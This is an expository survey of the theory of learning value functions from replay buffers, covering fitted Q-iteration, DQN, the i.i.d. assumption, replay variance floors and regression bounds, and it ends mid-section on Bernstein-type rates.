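# Sample complexity of learning value functions from replay buffers: the i.i.d. assumption and changing data distributions

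## Learning a value function from a replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and use it to train a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given choice. The training is a form of regression, which fits a function to pairs of inputs and numerical labels. Statisticians know a great deal about how regression error shrinks as the amount of data grows, provided that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is drawn separately from the same distribution. Data in a replay buffer are not i.i.d., but much of the theory assumes they are. Researchers are still studying how much of that theory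 applies to real buffers and how much data learning then requires.

### States, actions and the Bellman operator

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward with mean $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight. If every reward is at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, every discounted sum is at most $Q_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value.

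The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action in that state and then following the policy. The optimal Q-function $Q^*$ gives the largest expected sum any policy can achieve. A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if it takes the action with the highest value in each state, and a policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal.

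The Bellman operator $T$ turns any Q-function into a new one:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Applying $T$ once, usually called a backup, gives the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the best next action. Suppose that an action earns a reward of 1 and then leads to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The current Q-function assigns values of 5 and 3 to the two actions available in A, and 2 and 4 to the two in B. The best next value is 5 in A and 4 in B, which averages to 4.8 when weighted by probability, so the backup gives $1 + 0.9 \times 4.8 = 5.32$.

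$Q^*$ is the only function that $T$ leaves unchanged. Applying $T$ to two Q-functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. Value iteration starts from any Q-function and applies $T$ repeatedly, so it converges to $Q^*$, and after $k$ rounds the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes 44 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

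Some of the theory uses a finite horizon instead of a discount. *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022) uses episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Each step $h$ has its own Q-function, with values between 0 and $H$, and the Bellman operator computes the function for step $h$ from the one for step $h+1$. Applying it backwards from the end of the episode gives the exact Q-functions after $H$ backups.

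Both versions of value iteration need the mean rewards and the transition probabilities, which an agent learning from experience does not have. They also store a separate number for every state and action, and a problem such as a video game has far too many states for that.

### The Deep Q-Network

The best-known algorithm that gets round both obstacles is the Deep Q-Network (DQN). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels alone, and it beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The Q-function is a neural network $Q_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is one value for every possible action. Training repeats a short loop:

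1. The agent acts. With probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random action, and otherwise the one with the highest value under $Q_\theta$. In the 2013 experiments $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.
2. The agent stores the transition, the record $(s, a, r, s')$ of state, action, reward and next state. The buffer held the most recent million frames, and new ones overwrote the oldest.
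3. The algorithm samples a minibatch of 32 stored transitions uniformly at random.
4. For each of them it computes a label $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')$, or just $y = r$ if the game ended there. Here $\bar Q$ is the target network, an older copy of $Q_\theta$.
5. It takes one gradient step on $\theta$ that reduces the average of $(y - Q_\theta(s,a))^2$ over the minibatch.

The 2013 pseudocode computed labels with the current weights. Mnih et al. (2015) added a separate target network, which copies the weights of $Q_\theta$ every $C$ iterations and stays fixed in between (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

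The frozen copy matters because a loss that takes its labels and its predictions from the same function has the wrong minimum. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) show that the expected loss in that case is the mean squared gap between $Q$ and $TQ$ plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the best next value. In the example above, the best next value is 5 or 4 with a variance of 0.16, so the variance term adds $0.81 \times 0.16 \approx 0.13$ to the loss even when the Q-function has exactly the right value of 5.32. Gradient descent can reduce this term by pulling the values of A and B together, even if the two states are not equally good. With a frozen $\bar Q$, the variance no longer depends on $\theta$, so minimising the loss brings $Q_\theta$ close to $T\bar Q$.

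An agent can still learn from old experience after its policy changes. The policy determines which actions the agent takes, but it doesn't affect the distribution of the reward and next state that follow a given state and action. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) justifies the replay buffer on this ground. Experience replay goes back to work by Lin in 1992. According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), it replaces some of the agent's interaction with the environment with computation and memory, which are often easier to obtain.

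*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that the DQN agent takes four steps between minibatches. Each minibatch contains 32 transitions, so a transition is drawn about eight times on average before newer experience overwrites it. The number of distinct transitions in the buffer, $n$, therefore differs from the number of draws from it during training, $m$. After ten million steps with a buffer of one million transitions, $n$ is one million and $m$ is about eighty million.

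### Fitted Q-iteration

Theorists seldom analyse this loop directly. Most of them study fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2005 and which Riedmiller combined with neural networks in the same year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions, for instance all those that a network of a given architecture can represent, and start from $Q_0 = 0$. In round $k$, take $n$ transitions, compute the labels $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s_i', a')$, and set

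$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

After the last round, the agent acts greedily with respect to the final Q-function. Chen and Jiang note that the iterates can oscillate forever, but that error guarantees for a late iterate are still possible.

Papers that use this algorithm differ in where the $n$ transitions come from, and none samples them quite as a replay buffer does. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, draw a new i.i.d. batch from the same fixed distribution in every round. Chen and Jiang draw a single i.i.d. batch and reuse it in all rounds. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, collect a new batch for each round with a policy that depends on the whole history.

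DQN matches fitted Q-iteration most closely if the period between two updates of the target network is treated as one round. During that period $\bar Q$ corresponds to $Q_k$, and the weights at the end of it correspond to $Q_{k+1}$. The main difference is how fully each algorithm solves the regression. Fitted Q-iteration minimises the squared error over all its data, and Fan and colleagues assume that the optimiser finds the global minimum even though the problem is nonconvex for neural networks. DQN takes a limited number of small steps on random minibatches. The computation per step does not grow with the size of the data set, which Mnih and colleagues gave as its advantage over Riedmiller's method. For example, if the target network stays fixed for 10,000 gradient steps with minibatches of 32, a round consists of 320,000 draws, which miss about 73% of the transitions in a buffer of a million.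 The buffer's contents also change during the round as new transitions come in. Liu and colleagues, who also fit the full regression in their analysis, acknowledge the gap and argue that their algorithm keeps the features of DQN that matter for their purpose: deep networks, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration and replay.

What theorists get in return for the idealisation is a problem that statistics already understands.

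### One round is an ordinary regression

Fix the target network $\bar Q$, and write $X = (s,a)$ for the input and $Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')$ for the label. Given $X$, the only randomness left in $Y$ is that of the reward and the next state, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = (s,a)] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\Big] = (T\bar Q)(s,a).$$

The mean of the label is exactly the backup that value iteration would compute. Defining $\xi = Y - (T\bar Q)(X)$ gives the form in which Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, state the problem:

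$$Y = (T\bar Q)(X) + \xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi \mid X] = 0.$$

This is the standard regression model, an unknown function plus mean-zero noise. In the numerical example, the label is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ with probability 0.8, when the environment moves to A, and $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$ with probability 0.2, when it moves to B. The mean label is 5.32, so the noise is $+0.18$ in the first case and $-0.72$ in the second. Labels built from a Q-function bounded by $Q_{\max}$ are themselves at most $Q_{\max}$ in absolute value, so the noise is at most $2Q_{\max}$ in absolute value, and standard probability inequalities handle bounded noise easily.

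Squared error turns this into a statement about what the fit converges to. For any candidate $f$ that does not depend on the sample, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-(T\bar Q)(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2],$$

because the cross term contains $\mathbb{E}[\xi \mid X]$ and vanishes. The last term is the same for every $f$. With unlimited data, then, the best function in the class is the one closest to $T\bar Q$, and if the class contains $T\bar Q$ the regression performs one exact step of value iteration. With finite data it misses by some amount. That difference, $Q_{k+1} - TQ_k$ in the notation of fitted Q-iteration, is the Bellman error of round $k$.

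The derivation requires $\bar Q$ to be fixed before the environment draws the next state. Otherwise, $\bar Q$ may depend on which next state was drawn, and the average over $s'$ no longer gives $T\bar Q$.

### What a sample complexity result guarantees

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of transitions sufficient, or necessary, to reach a given error. Chen and Jiang prove a clean example for fitted Q-iteration. Take $n$ i.i.d. transitions, rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that is closed under $T$, so that a backup of any function in the class is again in the class. Pick a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and after enough rounds, the expected return of the final greedy policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon\,Q_{\max}$, provided that $n$ is of the order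 of

$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The concentrability coefficient $C$ bounds how many times more probable a state-action pair can be under any policy than in the data. It is large when the data rarely include state-action pairs that some policy would visit often.

The constant in front of the formula is unspecified, so the formula is more useful for showing how the data requirement scales than for calculating a particular number. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the data. Making the failure probability a thousand times smaller or enlarging the class adds only a little, since $\delta$ and the class size appear inside a logarithm. Raising the discount factor from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies the requirement by ten thousand. The exponent of $\epsilon$ changes in other settings. For neural networks and correlated data, Halgryn and colleagues obtain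 $\epsilon^{-2/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the target function's smoothness and dimension; at $\alpha = 1/2$, halving the error takes sixteen times the data.

Sample complexity results differ in what they count. In Chen and Jiang's theorem, $n$ covers all rounds together, whereas Fan and colleagues' requires $n$ new transitions in each of $K$ rounds, or $nK$ in total. Neither counts $m$. Drawing the same transitions more often can bring the optimiser closer to the minimum of the squared error, but the bound on the statistical error depends only on the number of distinct transitions. Liu and colleagues instead bound the regret, which adds up how far the agent's policy fell short of the optimal one in each episode, and so includes poor performance during learning.

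### Where buffer data depart from the i.i.d. model

Three features of the data weaken the usual argument for treating replayed transitions as i.i.d., which is that random sampling from a very large buffer comes close to i.i.d. sampling.

- Neighbouring transitions come from the same trajectory, where one record's next state is the following record's state, and so they are correlated.
- The policy that collects the data changes during training, so transitions from different periods follow different distributions; in an example from Mnih and colleagues, a switch of the preferred action from left to right moves the training data from one side of the screen to the other.
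- The same transitions re-enter later regressions, whose labels come from a Q-function that earlier regressions fitted to those very transitions.

Only the reuse of transitions breaks the regression equation itself. Haußmann and colleagues show that the label of a new transition still has mean $T\bar Q$ given its state and action, however strongly the transition depends on the past and whatever policy collected it, because the target network is fixed before the environment draws the next state. For a stored transition, the next state is part of the past, so given that past, the label is a known number and its noise is fixed. In the example, if the environment moved to B, the label is 0.72 below the true backup every time the transition is sampled, for as long as the target network gives A and B those values.

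## Why replay samples are treated as independent and identically distributed

Theorists who treat replayed transitions as i.i.d. know that the buffer holds trajectories generated by a changing policy. They give two reasons why random sampling should make the data nearly i.i.d., and a mathematical reason for wanting the assumption to hold.

### Arguments for the assumption

Random sampling spreads a minibatch over time, whereas an agent's latest 32 transitions would all come from the same few moments of a game. When DQN draws 32 transitions at random from a buffer of a million, the chance that some pair is consecutive is about one in a thousand, and the chance that some pair lies within 100 steps is about one in ten. Fan and colleagues see the purpose of replay as providing nearly uncorrelated samples, which make the gradient estimate less variable and so stabilise training. The argument is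 weaker for the regression that a whole round performs, because in a round of 320,000 draws, nearly half of the sampled transitions have an immediate neighbour in the sample too.

A large buffer also changes slowly. DQN collects four transitions per minibatch, so a round of 10,000 gradient steps adds 40,000 transitions and replaces 4% of a buffer of a million. Draws within a round therefore come from nearly the same pool. Over 25 rounds, however, the agent replaces the entire buffer, so the assumption of a fixed distribution is much harder to justify for all of training than for one round.

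The mathematical reason for the assumption is that averages of independent values are easy to bound. A regression bound has to show that a candidate function's average loss on the sample is close to its expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent values in an interval of length $b$ differs from its expected value by more than $t$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2nt^2/b^2)$. The proof turns the exponential of a sum into a product with one factor per sample, then uses independence to replace the expected value of the product with the product of the expected values. According to Halgryn and colleagues, the classical techniques that extend such bounds to a whole class of functions typically rely on i.i.d. data, and most analyses of deep Q-learning still assume it.

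Hoeffding's inequality holds even when the values have different distributions, but the bound then controls the error under the average of the samples' distributions. If all samples come from one distribution, the bound controls the error under that distribution.

### How analyses state it

Fan and colleagues make the strongest version of the assumption. They argue that a buffer of a million transitions, filled by a policy that sometimes acts at random, is "close to sampling independent transitions from an explorative policy". They then replace the buffer with a new batch from one fixed distribution in every round, so $Q_k$ depends only on earlier batches and the regression equation holds exactly. They say they assume i.i.d. data to simplify the analysis, and suggest that earlier work on single trajectories could extend the analysis to a fixed data set collected in advance. That earlier work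 assumes one fixed policy and a trajectory in which the dependence between samples fades as the time between them grows.

Liu and colleagues keep the replay buffer but assume only that samples from it are independent, without requiring them to be identically distributed. In episode $t$, their agent has stored $t-1$ transitions for each step $h$ of the horizon, which they acknowledge are neither independent nor identically distributed. They assume that a random sample of about $\varrho t$ of these transitions is independent, where $\varrho$ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1. Each sampled state-action pair may have its own distribution $\mu_j$, and the expected loss is taken over the average of the $\mu_j$. Their error bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs, and they check that it still works with this average as long as the samples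 are independent.

Some recent work separates the idealised algorithm from the real one. For example, *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses separate error terms for the reuse of transitions and for the replay distribution.

### Randomness in the draws and in the buffer

Randomness enters when the environment produces the transitions and again when the algorithm picks some of them for training. Once the buffer is fixed, uniform draws with replacement are i.i.d. from its empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ stored transitions probability $1/n$. This distribution differs from the one that produced the transitions. Even if the stored transitions were i.i.d., the draws would not be i.i.d. samples from the original distribution.

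A simple average makes the difference measurable. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be numbers computed from the stored transitions, such as the squared errors of one fixed candidate function, and suppose that they are i.i.d. with variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $m$ of them with replacement and call the average of the draws $A$. Given the buffer, $A$ has mean $\bar z$, the average of all $n$ stored values, and variance $s^2/m$, where $s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2$. The total variance of $A$ is the variance of its conditional mean plus the expected value of its conditional variance:

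$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar z) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2(1-1/n)}{m}.$$

The last step uses $\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \sigma^2/n$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-1/n)$.

With $n = 10{,}000$ stored values and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ draws, the buffer contributes $10^{-4}\sigma^2$ to the variance of $A$ and the draws contribute $0.9999 \times 10^{-6}\sigma^2$, so the standard deviation is about $0.01005\,\sigma$. Treating the million draws as independent samples would give $0.001\,\sigma$, which is about ten times too small. More draws from the same buffer cannot reduce the standard deviation below $\sigma/\sqrt n = 0.01\,\sigma$, because this limit depends only on the number of stored values.

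Any two draws pick the same stored value with probability $1/n$, so their correlation is only 1/10,000. But a million draws form about 500 billion pairs, and the small covariances add up to almost all of the variance of the average.

Within a single round of DQN, by contrast, about three quarters of the variance comes from drawing samples from the buffer. With a buffer of a million and 320,000 draws, the formula gives $1.0 \times 10^{-6}\sigma^2$ for the buffer and $3.1 \times 10^{-6}\sigma^2$ for the draws, and more gradient steps would reduce the second term. Each round makes new draws, but most of the stored next states stay in the buffer from one round to the next until newer experience replaces them.

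Han, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Variance Reduction via Resampling and Experience Replay*, find the same two parts in a wider class of estimators. They draw $B$ subsets of $k$ records each from the buffer, compute an estimate from every subset and average the estimates. The variance combines two terms,

$$\frac{k^2}{n}\,\zeta_{1,k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{B}\,\zeta_{k,k},$$

where $\zeta_{1,k}$ is the covariance between the estimates from two subsets that share one record, and $\zeta_{k,k}$ is the variance of the estimate from one subset. If each estimate is a plain mean, then $\zeta_{1,k} = \sigma^2/k^2$ and $\zeta_{k,k} = \sigma^2/k$. The terms become $\sigma^2/n$ and $\sigma^2/(Bk)$, which matches the formula above with $m = Bk$, apart from a factor close to 1.

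Their theorems compare this with an estimator that uses every record exactly once. If the number of draws $Bk$ grows faster than $n$, the resampled estimator's variance is no larger in the limit. Resampling can't help with a plain mean, because the mean of the buffer already has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and the draws only add to it. Any gain has to come from less stable estimators. One of their examples is least-squares temporal difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of given features and has to invert a matrix computed from the data. This inversion can be unstable on small data sets, and averaging over many subsets makes it more stable. In their experiments, the resampled versions varied less over 50 replications of the data. Resampling improves how the estimator uses the buffer but doesn't remove the $1/n$ term. The main theorems assume i.i.d. records,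 and an appendix extends them to several kinds of dependent data, such as stationary Markov chains.

### Replayed noise does not average to zero

The floor also appears in the regression equation. Given the buffer, the draws are i.i.d., so standard theorems apply to them. But the function recovered under those theorems is the average label in the buffer, which generally differs from $T\bar Q$. In the earlier example, the label was 5.5 if the environment moved to A and 4.6 if it moved to B, and the true backup was 5.32. Suppose the buffer holds ten records of this state and action, and the environment moved to B in three of them instead of the expected two. The average label is then $0.7 \times 5.5 + 0.3 \times 4.6 = 5.23$, and drawing more samples from the buffer does not change it. If the states are continuous, the buffer will usually hold only one record of each state-action pair, so the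 average label is that record's label, including its noise.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, analyze this bias in tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action and adjusts one value at a time. After every $K$ steps in the environment, their algorithm makes $M$ extra updates with transitions drawn uniformly from a buffer of unlimited size. The noise in an update from a new transition has mean zero, but the noise in a replay update has a mean equal to the gap between the average outcome in the buffer and the true expected outcome. They prove that the algorithm still converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps collecting enough new transitions of every state and action, since the gap then shrinks to zero as the buffer grows.

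Their bound depends on replay through a constant $c$, defined so that the agent visits all state-action pairs within $|S||A|/c$ iterations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Replay updates count as iterations, so with $M$ replay updates for every $K$ new steps, $c$ is at most $K/(M+K)$. In a simplified version that updates all pairs in every iteration, the number of iterations sufficient for a given error is proportional to $1/c$, up to logarithmic factors. DQN makes 32 replay updates for every 4 steps if each draw counts as an update, so $c$ is at most $1/9$. With $c = 1/9$, the bound on iterations is nine times what it would be with $c = 1$, but only one iteration in nine uses a new transition. These factors cancel, so the bound on the amount of new data is the same with or without replay, which is consistent with the $\sigma^2/n$ floor.

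In ordinary Q-learning, where the agent updates one state-action pair per step, the bound worsens much faster as $c$ falls. It contains the factor $(3|S||A|/c)^{\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\log(D_0/\epsilon)}$, where $D_0$ is an upper limit on the initial error and $\epsilon$ is the target error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, lowering $c$ from 1 to $1/9$ multiplies this factor by at least $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, whenever the logarithm is at least 1. The bound is too loose to show that heavy replay slows learning by nearly that much. Szlak and Shamir attribute the dependence on $c$ to error that builds up when the algorithm fits the buffer too closely and must then correct itself with new experience.

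They also construct a class of problems in which replay provably helps. In these problems, some transitions that matter for the optimal policy are rare compared with the length of the learning period, and Q-learning without replay fails to find the optimal policy. If the algorithm replays the buffer after the online phase, it converges to $Q^*$. Each Q-learning update passes value back by only one step, so a reward affects the states that lead to it only after many updates, and replay supplies those updates without further experience. This benefit is computational, so it is compatible with a statistical limit on what can be learned from the buffer's data.

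### Replay and correlation over time

The variance formula so far assumed i.i.d. stored values. For correlated ones, the term $\sigma^2/n$ gives way to the actual variance of the buffer average, which is usually larger. Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022), in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, derive the quantity that matters. They consider a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and a buffer with its latest $n$ values. Two minibatches, drawn separately and $\tau$ steps apart, have averages with covariance

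$$C_Y(\tau) = \sum_{|d|<n} w_d\, C_Z(\tau+d), \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{|d|}{n}\Big),$$

where $C_Z(j)$ is the covariance between two values of the original process that lie $j$ steps apart. The minibatch size does not appear. The weight $w_d$ is the probability that a random member of one minibatch and a random member of the other lie $\tau+d$ steps apart, and the weights add up to 1. Replay thus replaces the covariance at one gap with an average over many gaps, most of them long.

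They conclude that replay reduces the covariance by a factor of $n$. This holds for an uncorrelated process, where two minibatches from the same buffer have covariance $\sigma^2/n$. That is the buffer's part of the variance formula, and in general $C_Y(0)$ equals the variance of the buffer average. The reduction is smaller when values many steps apart are still correlated. If the correlation between values $j$ steps apart is $0.99^j$, a buffer of a million values gives a covariance of about $199\,\sigma^2/n$, so replay reduces it by a factor of only about 5,000. If the covariance were the same at every gap, the weighted average would leave it unchanged.

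The decorrelation result gives the covariance that remains between minibatches because they are drawn from the same random buffer. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues use their analysis to prove, without assuming i.i.d. samples, the convergence of an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value function together. Their proof holds the policy fixed while the value function converges, and it gives no rate in $n$. They note that stationarity is not typical of reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps improving. Measurements by Halgryn and colleagues in standard test environments also contradict the independence assumption.

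Nakul, Li and Pananjady (2026), in *Multiscale replay*, give a sharper comparison with i.i.d. data by using a different sampling scheme. They remark that earlier researchers had argued only informally that replay makes correlated data behave like i.i.d. data. Their algorithm works in epochs through a buffer from one Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each epoch uses samples a fixed gap apart, and the gap shrinks from one epoch to the next. In the early epochs the gaps are wide and the samples nearly independent. They prove a two-sided bound showing that the error then tracks that of the same updates on i.i.d. data. The algorithm does not need to know how quickly the chain's state becomes nearly independent of its earlier states.

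Nakul and colleagues compare their method with an older one that skips a fixed number of samples between updates. If that number is chosen well, the older method needs fewer updates than processing every sample in order, but reaches the same error once all the data have been used. The guarantees cover a chain with unchanging dynamics and problems such as evaluating a fixed policy with linear features. They do not cover uniform sampling from the buffer of an agent that is still learning.

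### Independence when the agent learns from its data

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues avoids correlation within a trajectory because each regression uses transitions from the same step $h$ of different episodes. If the policy never changed and the initial states were independent, those transitions would be independent even without replay. They are dependent because the policy in later episodes is learned from data collected in earlier ones.

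In an extreme example, an agent chooses between two actions, left and right. In the first episode, left leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. In all later episodes in the buffer, the agent prefers left if that outcome was good and right if it was bad, but takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Before the outcome is known, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of choosing left in each later episode. Once it is known, that probability is $1-\varepsilon/2$ if the outcome was good and $\varepsilon/2$ if it was bad. The correlation between the choices in any two later episodes is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is 0.81 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

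Random sampling can't remove this correlation, because the sampler chooses episodes without regard to their contents and the correlation is the same between neighbouring episodes as between episodes thousands apart. A larger sample doesn't help either. Among 10,000 sampled records, the share containing left will be close to 95% or close to 5%, each with probability one half. If the records were independent with an even chance of left, the probability of a share above 90% would be below $10^{-1000}$ by Hoeffding's inequality.

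Real agents revise their preferences as more data come in, so the dependence is usually weaker than in the example. Liu and colleagues suggest that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration favours independence, and a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the correlation in the example. But the correlation disappears only at $\varepsilon = 1$, when the agent ignores everything it has learned. They accept in their conclusion that independence holds only approximately. Because $\varrho$ is below 1, the sample size in their bound never exceeds the number of stored transitions, so their analysis avoids the worst consequence of treating draws as new data.

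Even if the episodes were independent, their algorithm would have a problem because it uses the same episodes to fit the Q-function at every step. It fits these functions backwards from the end of the horizon, and the next state in an episode's record for step $h$ is the starting state in its record for step $h+1$. The algorithm has therefore already used that next state to fit the function that supplies the label for step $h$.

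## How regression bounds turn function-class complexity into a rate in the number of samples

Suppose the i.i.d. assumption holds for one round of fitted Q-iteration. The target network $\bar Q$ stays fixed, and the algorithm receives $n$ new transitions whose state-action pairs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ come independently from one distribution $\mu$. The label $Y_i$ has mean $g(X_i)$, where $g = T\bar Q$ is the backup the round is meant to learn. Regression bounds then limit the round's Bellman error in terms of $n$ and the complexity of the class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions.

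### Three sources of error

Write $\|f-g\|_\mu^2$ for the mean squared difference between $f$ and $g$ under $\mu$. Let $L(f)$ be the expected squared loss of $f$ on a new transition and $\hat L(f)$ its average loss on the $n$ transitions in the sample. $L(f)$ equals $\|f-g\|_\mu^2$ plus the variance of the label noise, which is the same for every $f$. If $f^\dagger$ is the function in $\mathcal{F}$ closest to $g$ and $\hat f$ is the function that the optimiser returns, then

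$$\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2 = \|f^\dagger-g\|_\mu^2 + \Big(\big[L(\hat f)-L(f^\dagger)\big]-\big[\hat L(\hat f)-\hat L(f^\dagger)\big]\Big) + \big[\hat L(\hat f)-\hat L(f^\dagger)\big].$$

- The approximation error, $\|f^\dagger-g\|_\mu^2$, is what remains if the class has no function equal to $g$. More data do not reduce it.
- The estimation error, in the large round brackets, is the amount by which the sample misjudges the difference in loss between $\hat f$ and $f^\dagger$. It shrinks as $n$ grows.
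- The optimisation error is the amount by which the sample loss of $\hat f$ exceeds the lowest sample loss in the class. The last bracket can't be larger than this.

The bounds below leave out the optimisation error, because they all assume, like Fan and colleagues, that training finds the global minimum.

### A bound for a finite class

The simplest case is a finite class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions that includes $g$. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so that all labels and candidate functions lie between 0 and $Q_{\max}$.

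Fix one candidate $f$ before looking at the data. For each transition, let

$$Z_i = (f(X_i)-Y_i)^2-(g(X_i)-Y_i)^2$$

be the amount by which the loss of $f$ exceeds the loss of $g$. Its mean is $\|f-g\|_\mu^2$, and it lies between $-Q_{\max}^2$ and $Q_{\max}^2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average $\bar Z$ over the sample falls more than $t$ below its mean with probability at most $\exp(-nt^2/2Q_{\max}^4)$.

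A bound for one fixed function is not enough, because the optimiser chooses $\hat f$ after seeing the data. A bad function may have a low loss on this sample by luck, and the optimiser would then pick it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions is lucky is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, $|\mathcal{F}|\exp(-nt^2/2Q_{\max}^4)$. Setting this equal to a failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives $t = Q_{\max}^2\sqrt{2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n}$.

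The minimiser $\hat f$ has a sample loss no higher than that of $g$, so its $\bar Z$ is at most zero. Since its $\bar Z$ is also at most $t$ below the mean, the mean is at most $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2 \le Q_{\max}^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm because the probability that some poor function fits the data well by chance grows at most in proportion to the number of functions and shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

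Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, apply the same two steps to fitted Q-iteration on $J$ related tasks with $n$ transitions each. The tasks share a representation, which maps state-action pairs to features and comes from a class $\Phi$. Each task also has its own function of these features, from a class $\Psi$. The combined class therefore has $|\Phi||\Psi|^J$ members. Apart from the terms for the failure probability, the ratio under the square root is

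$$\frac{\ln|\Phi| + J\ln|\Psi|}{nJ} = \frac{\ln|\Phi|}{nJ} + \frac{\ln|\Psi|}{n}.$$

Kausthubh and Bharadwaj describe the error as falling like $1/\sqrt{nJ}$, but only the part due to the shared representation falls with the number of tasks $J$. If $\ln|\Phi|$ is 1,000 and $\ln|\Psi|$ is 10, the ratio $(\ln|\Phi|/J + \ln|\Psi|)/n$ is $1{,}010/n$ for one task, $110/n$ for ten tasks and $20/n$ for a hundred, and adding more tasks never brings it below $10/n$.

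### Why squared loss gives a faster rate

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of $Z$, which is the same for good and bad candidates. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and a candidate close to $g$ has a small variance. Factoring the difference of squares shows why:

$$Z = \big(f(X)-g(X)\big)\big(f(X)+g(X)-2Y\big).$$

The right-hand factor is at most $2Q_{\max}$ in absolute value, so

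$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \le \mathbb{E}[Z^2] \le 4Q_{\max}^2\,\|f-g\|_\mu^2.$$

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) contains this calculation line by line for a variant of fitted Q-iteration whose labels multiply each next value by a filter. Chen and Jiang use the same idea for standard fitted Q-iteration.

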